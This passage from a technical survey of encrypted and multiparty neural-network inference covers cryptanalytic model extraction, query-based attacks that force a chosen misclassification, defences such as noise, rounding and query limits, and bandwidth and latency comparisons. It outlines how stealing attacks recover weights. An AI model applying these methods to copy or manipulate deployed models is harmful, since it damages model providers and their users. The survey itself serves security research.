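Of these, only SONNI is designed to withstand a client and host that collude, but it is also the furthest from running a real network. The MPC systems already run deep networks, but their security depends on the hosts staying independent. *Towards Practical Privacy-Preserving Solution for Outsourced Neural Network Inference* (Liu and Zhang, 2022) instead combines homomorphic encryption with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the host should not be able to read, so the provider also has to trust the hardware.

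The arrangements also differ in how much work the provider must do. With multikey encryption, it must help decrypt every answer, and with SONNI it must also prepare and check tests. In SECO, it must run the gateway. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the provider can leave the rest of the work to the hosts after distributing its shares, but it then cannot see what they do with them.

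## What the answers themselves give away

A client can copy a model from its answers. No security proof for FHE or MPC covers this risk, because even a trusted third party running the model would give the client those answers. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) observed that work on secure inference "often implicitly assumes that total leakage from the predictions is small".

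Most papers exclude the problem because better encryption cannot solve it, and withholding the answers or making them less precise would change the service. Excluding it is a fair way to limit a proof, but the provider still has to deal with the risk. Zama's *360 Privacy for Machine Learning* notes that under FHE, even encrypted weights are not safe from a user who can send any number of queries.

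### Exact weights, an equivalent network or a lookalike

Exact extraction recovers every weight as the server has it. The Muse and SEEK attacks achieved this only by tampering with the protocol. From answers alone, a client can at best build an equivalent network, one that matches the original on every input. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) cites the possible reordering of neurons as one reason attackers aim for equivalence instead of exact extraction.

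In practice the match is approximate. Carlini and colleagues call a copy g of a network f (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

for inputs x from a given set. In words, the two answers differ by more than ε on at most a fraction δ of the inputs.

A lookalike only has to behave like the original on ordinary inputs. An attacker usually trains one on the answers it has collected. Chen and Fan distinguish copies that imitate the original's answers, including its mistakes, from copies that do the task equally well. In their comparison of published attacks, the most efficient lookalike attacks needed less than one query per weight, worked on networks of any depth and used only class labels.

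A competitor that wants to sell its own diagnoses may need only a model that gives similar answers. Recovering accurate weights creates further risks. Carlini and colleagues point out that full access to a model makes it easy to construct inputs that fool it, and can let an attacker reconstruct identifiable faces from the training data.

### Scores, probabilities and labels

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. Many services convert the logits to probabilities with softmax, and some return only the label of the highest. Three sets of scores show what each step removes:

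| Logits | Probabilities | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | first class |
| 12, 11, 10 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | first class |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 49.0%, 44.4%, 6.6% | first class |

Probabilities hide only a constant added to all the logits. The client can still calculate the difference between two logits by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For example, the logarithm of 66.5/24.5 is about 1. The label hides much more, because it is the same in all three rows. It gives precise information only at the boundary between two classes, where their scores are equal, and finding such boundaries takes many queries.

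*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), by Tramèr and colleagues, describes attacks that build an equivalent model from a server's answers. According to Chen and Fan, these attacks needed 0.5 to 5 queries per weight when the server returned scores and 20 to 50 when it returned labels. The label attack also worked only on single-layer models.

### How far extraction had come by late 2026

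*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to 1994, when Fefferman proved that the output of a network with sigmoid activations determines its architecture and weights, apart from trivial rearrangements. Practical attacks came later, with Lowd and Meek reverse-engineering spam filters in 2005 and Tramèr and colleagues copying models behind commercial prediction services in 2016.

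Carlini and colleagues made extraction far more precise in 2020 by treating a network like a cipher. Their attack relies on the kinks in a ReLU network's output. For example, 3·ReLU(2x − 4) is flat until x reaches 2, then rises with a slope of 6. An attacker can tell from the kink's position where the neuron switches on, and from its size how strongly the neuron affects the answer.

The attack recovered a network with 100,000 weights in under an hour, using about three million queries, with an error of at most 2⁻²⁵ on any input. The attacker had to know the architecture, be able to choose any input and see complete scores computed in 64-bit arithmetic. Finding the signs of the weights took exponential time, which limited the attack to about three hidden layers. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues made that step efficient and reported results on a network with eight hidden layers and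 1.2 million weights, but they assumed the attacker already knew the weights' absolute values.

Liu and colleagues were the first to run the whole attack on networks with eight hidden layers. They recovered almost all the weights, with a relative error of at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space. Each hidden layer had only eight neurons, though, so they tested the attack only on narrow networks. In the version for small color pictures, about 98% of the roughly 25,000 weights are in the first layer.

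Researchers have also relaxed the other conditions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that recovers the number and width of the layers, as well as the weights, of fully connected ReLU networks. The attack guesses each layer's width, then looks for patterns that appear only if the guess is right. The researchers argue that if this is feasible, hiding the architecture is not a promising way to protect a model. For small networks, this makes FHE's apparent advantage in hiding the architecture less valuable.

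Attacks that see only labels have made less progress. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, described a method that is efficient in theory. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), the computation was so heavy that they tested it only with inside access to the network. Without that access, the 2026 method recovered the weights of the first two layers and of 26 neurons in the third, up to a scaling factor for each neuron, in a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons each.

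A provider can also try to train a network to resist extraction. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, presented the first defence of this kind, which pushes neurons toward similar weights to make them harder for an attacker to tell apart. Existing attacks did not succeed against it within 48 hours. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, found that the defence had mainly disrupted the step in which the attack sorts its measurements by neuron. A better sorting rule raised recovery of the protected first layer from 0% to 100% on all six networks they tested.

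These methods still do not work on large models. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the efficient attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic and small or simple networks, and do not apply to the paper's own larger convolutional models, which use 16-bit numbers.

In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) attacked one block of a small vision transformer, a target closer to modern designs. They recovered most of the directions of its first-layer weights with 8,193 queries and built a replacement block with 12,000 more. With the replacement, the classifier gave the same answer as the original on more than 92% of pictures. But the attacker has to feed numbers directly into the block and read its raw output. The client of a one-round FHE service can do neither, and in a mixed protocol the output would be masked. The number of queries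 also grows with the square of the block's input width, so by the same formula it would be about 1.2 million at BERT-base's width of 768.

### Smooth activations

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that an activation without kinks would prevent their attack. That might have reassured providers that use FHE with polynomial activations, which have no kinks.

Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) showed in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* that extraction does not require kinks. Their attack recovers weights and biases from networks with GELU, SiLU, sigmoid and other smooth activations, and can identify the activation function if the provider keeps it secret. It requires the activation to become nearly linear outside a narrow region. SiLU, for example, is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones.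 Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026) covered further functions, including leaky ReLU and ELU, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, both when the server returns scores and when it returns only labels. They suggest that mixing several activations in a network may make it harder to copy.

Neither team's summary of its results mentions the polynomial activations used under FHE. The square function in CryptoNets does not meet Asselineau and colleagues' condition, because its slope keeps growing. A polynomial approximation of SiLU is accurate only over a fixed range. The published claims therefore show neither that networks with polynomial activations are vulnerable nor that they are safe.

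Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, found that the arithmetic of private inference itself can create abrupt jumps even when the activation is smooth. In the earlier examples modulo 100, the numbers from 50 to 99 stood for negative values, so a value that rises from 49 to 50 counts as −50. An attacker who can cause such wraparounds can use them much as the 2020 attack used kinks.

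Zhang and colleagues report recovering all the parameters of networks with smooth activations, at much lower precision than earlier work needed. This weakens the hope that the coarse arithmetic of private inference protects the weights. It also means that an attacker can learn more about a network through a private inference service than through an ordinary one. The security proof still holds, because the trusted third party in the proof would compute the same function, including any wraparounds.

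### Changing an answer without copying the model

A client may want a particular answer rather than the model. PI-Attack, an attack on FHE-based systems by Xue and colleagues, changes answers but does not steal weights. In their example, an ordinary user wants a face recognition system that works on encrypted pictures to accept them as an administrator.

The attacker makes small changes to a picture, starting with broad patterns rather than fine detail, and uses the returned scores to judge which changes help the attack. This works without any flaw in the encryption, because the attack relies on the accurate scores the attacker receives.

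Xue and colleagues say their attack needs three to eight times fewer queries than earlier black-box methods, but the averages they report show a smaller gap. Their attack took an average of 201.5 queries to get small color pictures classified as a chosen wrong class, while two earlier attacks each took about 302. It succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 72% and 74% for the earlier attacks. They capped queries at 300, which may hide part of the difference.

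Their defence, RobPI, adds fresh random noise to the scores before the client gets them. Unlike noise flooding in an exact scheme, this noise has to stay in the answer. It works because the attacker compares two answers that differ very little. If the real difference is A and the noise in each answer has standard deviation σ, the noise reverses the apparent direction with probability

½ − ½ · erf(A / 2σ)

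where erf is the error function from statistics. With σ = 0.1, a difference of 0.05 looks reversed 36% of the time, so the attacker often keeps the wrong change. The same formula gives the chance that noise swaps the two highest scores. On most of the test pictures these were more than 0.5 apart, which makes a swap less likely than 0.02%.

Xue and colleagues compared their defence with earlier ones on the same pictures:

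| Defence | Attack fails to reach a chosen class | Attack fails to cause any error | Accuracy on normal pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the input | 39.2% | 2.0% | 72.9% |
| Training on manipulated pictures | 86.2% | 49.1% | 67.9% |
| RobPI | 88.0% | 56.2% | 74.1% |
| RobPI, with noise in training | 91.9% | 63.4% | 74.6% |

Noise added to the input does poorly because polynomial activations shrink it as it passes through the network. RobPI does better on every measure, but more than a third of the attempts to cause some error still succeed. The comparison shows that RobPI reduces accuracy less than the alternatives do, but it has no row for an undefended network, so readers can't calculate the size of that reduction.

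An attacker can send the same picture several times and average the answers. With three repetitions, the defence stopped 83.5% of attacks aimed at a chosen class, down from 91.9% without repetition. With five, it stopped 92.0%, because the repetitions used up the attacker's 300 queries. The defence therefore depends partly on the query limit.

Xue and colleagues propose noise with an average of 3 instead of 0 and report that it raised the figure from 83.5% to 90.7%. It is hard to see why this would help, because a constant shift cancels out when the attacker subtracts one answer from another. Their other remedy, adding noise one layer earlier, raised the figure to 85.8% but lowered accuracy to 70.8%.

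### Defences that don't require reading the queries

The provider of an ordinary prediction service can inspect its users' queries and block pictures that look unnatural, or users who send hundreds of nearly identical pictures. Under FHE or MPC, the server sees only who sent a query and when. It could run a detector inside the protocol, but every honest client would have to wait for the extra computation.

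The server can still count queries. A hospital that sends ten scans a day would need about 800 years to make the three million queries of the 2020 attack. Slow inference also delays an attack. Orion took 301 seconds to run ResNet-20 on one processor thread, and at that speed three million answers would take 28 years. But the small networks that these attacks can handle run much faster. LoLA takes 0.23 seconds, so the same number of answers would take eight days. An attacker can also spread queries over many accounts. A query limit that stops precise extraction may do little against the other threats, because PI-Attack needs only a few hundred queries and a lookalike may need fewer queries than the model has weights.

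Coarser answers, such as a label alone or rounded scores, are easier to provide in a mixed protocol than under CKKS. A mixed protocol can select the label with MPC, while under CKKS the server has to approximate the comparison or rounding with polynomials. The server cannot leave the rounding to the client, because a malicious client would keep the full scores.

Rounding also protects less than it first appears to. *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a student project at MIT by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, found that rounding scores to 32 bits stopped the 2020 attack completely. An attack designed for rounded answers, which compares inputs that are further apart, still worked on small networks at 20 bits but failed in five of six tests at 16 bits. Rounding to 16 bits changes the scores by only about five parts in a million, which would hardly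 bother a user. But Noman and colleagues also report a preliminary success at 8 bits on a network with one more layer, so 16 bits may not be a safe setting. Hasan and Vassilev likewise found that rounding to four decimal places, or adding a similar amount of noise, defeated their attack only until they adapted it.

Combining several models is another way to reveal less about each. *MIOPE* (Maat, Davies and colleagues, 2025) lets a client query models from several providers under homomorphic encryption and combines the results with MPC, so the client never sees any single model's answer. In tests on regression models, accuracy could be only marginally lower than with one centrally trained model. However, the providers have to cooperate, and the client can still learn to imitate the combined answer.

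A client can reduce the effect of added noise by repeating a query and averaging the answers. An ordinary server could prevent this by recognizing the repeated query and returning the same noisy answer. A server under FHE cannot recognize the repetition, because encrypting the same picture twice gives two ciphertexts that look unrelated. It has to choose the noise independently of its earlier answers, so each repetition improves the client's estimate of the true score.

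## What each approach asks of the client's device and connection

In the hospital example, what the hospital has to do also depends on which protocol the company chooses. Some protocols need little more than an upload and a download, while others keep the hospital's computer and internet connection busy until the answer is ready.

### What grows with the network's depth

The client's device has to make keys, encrypt and decrypt data, and do any other computing required of it during inference. The demands on its connection depend on the keys it uploads, the other data it sends and receives, the number of communication rounds, and how long it has to stay online.

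| | One-round FHE | Garbled circuit throughout | Mixed protocol | Client-aided inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys to upload | Many, and larger for deeper networks until the server bootstraps | Almost none | Enough for one layer | Enough for one layer |
| Encryption and decryption | Input and answer | None | Every layer | Every layer |
| Other computing | None | Every gate | Every activation, under MPC | Every activation, in the clear |
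| Data per query | Input and answer | Grows with the network | Grows with each layer | Grows with each layer |
| Rounds | One | A fixed number | Grow with depth | One per linear layer |
| Time online | To send and to collect | Throughout | Throughout | Throughout |

Under one-round FHE, a deeper network means a longer wait but little extra work for the client, apart from larger keys and ciphertexts. A CKKS ciphertext consists of two polynomials with N coefficients each, and every coefficient is a number modulo Q. Its size in bits is therefore

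2 · N · log₂ Q

Each successive multiplication uses up part of Q, so a deeper network needs a larger Q, which in turn needs a larger N to stay secure. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (Cheerla, Ben Othmane and Morozov, 2025) lists SEAL's limits on Q as 438 bits for N = 16,384 and 881 bits for N = 32,768. A ciphertext is 1.8 megabytes at the first limit and 7.2 megabytes at the second, so doubling the room for multiplications makes the ciphertext four times as large.

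Bootstrapping stops this growth but needs extra keys. In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) put the evaluation keys of bootstrapped systems at several gigabytes. Uploading two gigabytes over a slow home connection of 1.25 megabytes per second takes about 27 minutes. The client uploads each set of keys only once.

Mixed protocols and client-aided inference avoid this because every layer starts from a fresh ciphertext, but each layer adds data to transfer and rounds of communication. Checks against malicious clients add more traffic, mostly during preparation.

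### CKKS and garbled circuits on one small network

Cheerla and colleagues built the same two-layer network twice, once with CKKS in SEAL and once as garbled circuits in TinyGarble2.0, a framework from Intel. The network takes three numbers as input and computes

y = Sigmoid(W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)

where the sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Both versions replace the sigmoid with the polynomial 0.5 + 0.197z − 0.004z². The CKKS version also replaces ReLU with z², while the garbled circuit computes it exactly, on fractions stored as whole numbers. The CKKS parameters were N = 16,384 and a Q of 240 bits.

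Client and server both followed the protocol and ran on the same virtual machine, which had eight virtual processors and 32 gigabytes of memory on an Intel i5-10400T. Each measurement is from five runs:

| | Garbled circuit | CKKS |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one query | about 0.04 seconds | about 4.8 seconds |
| Client's memory | 11 MB | 705 MB |
| Server's memory | 11 MB | 1,054 MB |
| Data sent in both directions | 3.76 MiB | 151.5 MiB |
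| Rounds | 7 | 1 |
| Largest deviation from the unencrypted answer | 23% | 122% |

(One MiB is about 1.05 megabytes.) The unencrypted network took 0.24 milliseconds.

Setup takes nearly all of the CKKS time, about 4.8 seconds compared with 0.02 seconds for each layer. These figures come from Cheerla and colleagues, who nevertheless attribute the slowdown to operations on ciphertexts. A client that reused its keys would wait much less for its second answer, perhaps not much longer than with the garbled circuit.

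Most of the CKKS traffic is also a one-off. The client uploads about 150 MiB at the start, mainly keys, and each query then adds about 1 MiB. The server has to send a new garbled circuit for every query. After n queries the totals, in MiB, are roughly

CKKS: 150 + n

Garbled circuit: 3.76n

From the 55th query onward, CKKS has sent less data in total. A hospital submitting ten scans a day would reach that point on the sixth day.

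Because both parties ran on the same machine, the times exclude network transfer. At 1.25 megabytes per second, the first CKKS query would take about 127 seconds to transfer and each later one less than a second. The garbled circuit would take about three seconds every time. The split between uploads and downloads also matters, because home connections usually upload more slowly than they download. The client uploads almost all of the CKKS data, but only 268 KiB of the garbled circuit's.

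The garbled circuit uses six of its seven rounds for oblivious transfer, two for each input number, and the last to reveal the answer. An implementation that handled all the inputs together would not need more rounds for a larger input.

The deviations are little evidence about the accuracy of FHE in general, because the weights were fixed and the network wasn't trained with z², whereas CryptoNets was. Cheerla and colleagues also claim that CKKS keeps the model fully confidential, but they describe no noise flooding, and the proven form of it would destroy more precision than their ciphertexts hold.

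These results are hard to extrapolate to a useful network. The garbled circuit's traffic grew by about 1.7 MiB per layer. From this, Cheerla and colleagues estimate 8.5 to 17 MiB for five to ten layers, but the estimate holds only for layers as tiny as these. They expect CKKS to take 20 to 60 seconds for five to ten convolutional layers, based partly on another team's measurements. They found that an extra layer adds almost nothing under CKKS, but this is true only until Q is used up and the client has to make larger keys.

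### One round or many for image classifiers

*Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* compares Orion, a one-round system, with SAFHIRE, a client-aided one. Both used a single processor thread, on an AMD EPYC 7K62 server for the two smaller networks and an Intel Xeon Platinum 8272L server for ResNet-34. The SAFHIRE times include transfer at 1.25 megabytes per second:

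| Network | Picture size | Orion (seconds) | SAFHIRE, 8-bit sums | SAFHIRE, 16-bit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 32 × 32 | 866.5 | 114.0 | 189.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 64 × 64 | 1,253.9 | 452.0 | 739.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 224 × 224 | 10,819.6 | 3,164.0 | 5,298.0 |

SAFHIRE's headline 7.6-fold speed-up is for ResNet-20 with 8-bit sums, but the paper reports accuracy only for 12 and 16 bits. With 16-bit sums, SAFHIRE was 4.6 times faster than Orion on ResNet-20 and about twice as fast on the larger networks. Orion's own paper reported 301 seconds for ResNet-20 with SiLU and 618 with ReLU, so times measured on different machines in different papers are a poor basis for comparison.

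A SAFHIRE client can save the server work by uploading extra encrypted versions of its data. The effect on ResNet-18 with 12-bit sums was as follows:

| Extra data | Traffic (MB) | Client computing (seconds) | Server computing (seconds) | Transfer (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 0.3 | 888.8 | 63.9 | 953.1 |
| Some | 131.0 | 1.2 | 415.2 | 104.8 | 521.2 |
| Most | 499.0 | 5.7 | 371.6 | 399.2 | 776.5 |

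In the last row, transferring 499 megabytes at 1.25 megabytes per second takes about 400 seconds, which is longer than the server's computation. The client spends 294 more seconds on transfer than in the middle row to save the server 44 seconds. The largest upload gives the fastest answer only on connections above about 9.4 megabytes per second. The unencrypted picture is 12 kilobytes.

The transfer times are traffic divided by connection speed, so they don't include the delay in each round. That makes little difference here, since 20 rounds with a delay of 70 milliseconds each would add 1.4 seconds.

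The client's share of the computation also ran on a server processor. A phone would be slower, but even at a tenth of the speed it would finish in under a minute. The connection is the harder requirement, because a SAFHIRE client has to stay connected, whereas an Orion client could disconnect for the 21 minutes that ResNet-18 takes and collect the answer later. SAFHIRE's designers say that a round usually takes seconds and that a client could resume an interrupted session.

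For ResNet-34, traffic reached 3,427 megabytes, which takes 46 minutes to transfer. The totals seem to leave out the one-time key upload, which is probably much larger for Orion because Orion uses bootstrapping.

When the server computes faster, the connection accounts for more of the wait. On an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, SAFHIRE computed ResNet-20 with 8-bit sums in 11.3 seconds, but the transfer raised the total to 25.7 seconds. Concrete-ML's hybrid mode exchanged 23.1 gigabytes to process one picture with ResNet-18. The computing took 357.5 seconds on 32 threads, but the transfer would take more than five hours at 1.25 megabytes per second.

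### Transformers

In *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare NEXUS, their one-round CKKS system, with the mixed protocols BOLT and BumbleBee. All three ran BERT-base on 128 tokens. BOLT's code was not public, so they used the results in the BOLT paper and copied its set-up of two machines with 3.7 GHz Intel Xeon processors, using 32 threads.

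BOLT exchanges 59.61 gigabytes in 10,509 rounds for one inference. NEXUS exchanges 164 megabytes in one round, and BumbleBee about 54 times as much as NEXUS, or 8.8 gigabytes. The times for two of the non-linear functions show how much the connection matters. The local network carried 3 gigabits per second with a delay of 0.8 milliseconds per round trip, and the internet connection 100 megabits per second with a delay of 80 milliseconds:

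| Function | System | Traffic (GB) | Local network (seconds) | Internet (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | BOLT | 17.2 | 14 | 774 |
| GELU | BumbleBee | 3.3 | 24 | 338 |
| GELU | NEXUS | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| Softmax | BOLT | 16.9 | 16 | 775 |
| Softmax | BumbleBee | 1.7 | 23 | 241 |
| Softmax | NEXUS | 0 | 47 | 47 |

BOLT is about three times faster than NEXUS on the local network and about 17 times slower over the internet. If each of BOLT's 10,509 rounds takes 80 milliseconds, the delays alone add up to 14 minutes.

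NEXUS averaged 857 seconds per text for the whole network on 32 threads, up to 3.6 times faster than BOLT and 1.8 times faster than BumbleBee. Four A100 graphics processors reduced the average to 37.3 seconds. On the same hardware, Llama-3-8B took 51.8 seconds to produce one token from an eight-token input. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take almost an hour and a half.

These times are averages over a batch, whose size Zhang and colleagues give as 32 texts in one place and 128 in another. At 857 seconds each, 32 texts take 7.6 hours, and a client presumably gets no answer until the whole batch is finished. *LEAF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise puts current FHE methods at more than five hours for 32 inputs. *MOAI* (2026) reports 9.6 minutes per text for BERT on ordinary processors and 2.36 minutes with graphics processors, averaged over 256 texts, so the full batch would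 take about 41 hours and 10 hours respectively. Because MOAI and NEXUS use different batch sizes, these averages do not show which is faster. Clients with different keys cannot normally share a batch, so a hospital with a single report to analyze would not get these average times.

*Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025) describes a newer mixed protocol that sends 1/21 as much data as BOLT and half as much as BumbleBee. Applying those ratios to the figures above still gives roughly three to four gigabytes for one text.

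Zhu and colleagues count seven MPC rounds per transformer layer in EncFormer, or 84 for BERT-base. This total is not directly comparable with BOLT's 10,509 rounds because Zhu and colleagues seem to count each multiplication or comparison as one round, although a comparison can take several messages. They also seem to leave out the conversions between ciphertexts and shares. EncFormer also saves rounds by replacing softmax with (x + c)⁵/R, where c and R are fixed public numbers.

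### The work before the single round

A NEXUS client must do a lot of work before its single round. In a preparation phase, the server sends it the weights that will multiply its input, encrypted under the server's key. The client multiplies the encrypted weights by random numbers, adds a layer of encryption with its own key and sends back the result. Later it sends its input masked by the same random numbers, as in Delphi. A 768 × 768 matrix contains 589,824 weights, and the client handles each as a separate ciphertext. The client also ends up with an encrypted copy of these weights, which carries the same long-term risk as in Nimbus.

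*Euston* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 3,100 times less of this preparation for the client than in NEXUS and 8.8 times better performance overall. The client masks its input with a table of random numbers. To save bandwidth, it breaks this table down into several parts, encrypts only the smallest and sends the others unencrypted. For 128 tokens with 768 numbers each, it encrypts 128 numbers instead of 98,304. This reduces the bandwidth for sending the input by a factor of about 2.8.

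The shortcut exposes the client's data. Zhao and Wang (2026) showed in *Breaking Euston* that the unencrypted parts reveal enough about the mask for the server to reconstruct the input closely. Even a semi-honest server can do this, because it needs only the messages it receives in a normal run. The reconstructed numbers had a relative error of about 3.6% in tests on three collections of text with BERT-base, and about 18% on small color pictures. Making the mask larger did not help protect the input.

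Zhao and Wang also prove that the expected relative error is at most

1/√n

where n is the width of the input. For BERT-base, n is 768 and the limit is 3.6%, which matches the experiments. Wider models would therefore leak their clients' inputs even more accurately.

The attack applies only to how Euston sends the input, so Euston's faster methods for the server's computation may still be sound. But a client that encrypted the whole mask would lose the savings that Gao and colleagues' figures for the client probably depend on.

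### Three methods on the same hardware

Huang and colleagues tested FHE and two kinds of MPC on the same equipment, which removed many of the differences between papers. Each machine had an Intel Xeon Gold 6448Y processor and an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. For FHE they used NEXUS on BERT and Cheddar, a CKKS library, on ResNet. For MPC they used an improved version of CrypTen and two systems based on function secret sharing, Sigma for BERT and Orca for ResNet. In both kinds of MPC, two servers that do not collude share the computation.

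They simulated the connections between the servers. The local network carries one gigabyte per second with a delay of 0.02 milliseconds, and the slowest long-distance connection carries 70 megabytes per second with a delay of 70 milliseconds. The times are in seconds for a single input:

| Network | Connection | CrypTen, with preparation | Function secret sharing, with preparation | Function secret sharing, after preparation | FHE |
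|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Local | 0.074 | 0.21 | 0.024 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-20 | Long-distance | 14 | 9.4 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| BERT-Tiny | Local | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 4.0 |
| BERT-Tiny | Long-distance | 33 | 12 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| BERT-base | Local | 9.1 | 24 | 2.3 | 149 (estimate) |
| BERT-base | Long-distance | 243 | 301 | 47 | 149 (estimate) |

MPC is much faster on the local network. Over the long-distance connection, FHE is fastest for the two small networks, and also for BERT-base if preparation time is included. The BERT-base figure for FHE is an estimate because the largest layers did not fit in the graphics processor's memory. The long-distance connection in this test is still 56 times faster than the one assumed for SAFHIRE, so the MPC systems would be at a much greater disadvantage if the client had to take part over a home connection.

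When two servers do the computing, any phone can handle the client's part. A client that took the place of one server would take on that server's load. Function secret sharing needed 18.9 gigabytes of main memory for BERT-base, more than most phones have, and most of it held keys. CrypTen needed 0.7 gigabytes of main memory and 4 gigabytes on the graphics processor.

*FuseFSS*, which also uses two servers, needs 20% to 24% less key data than Sigma. After preparation, it ran BERT-base on 128 tokens in 3.36 seconds on a local network and 9.94 seconds on a long-distance one. Sigma took 11.12 seconds in the same long-distance test and about four times as long, 47 seconds, under the different conditions of Huang and colleagues' slowest setting.

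Huang and colleagues expect FHE to catch up over time, because processors have improved faster than long-distance connections. They calculate that even if computing speeds up 100 times more than communication, FHE will struggle to match function secret sharing when preparation time is excluded. If preparation time is included, function secret sharing soon becomes the slowest of the three.
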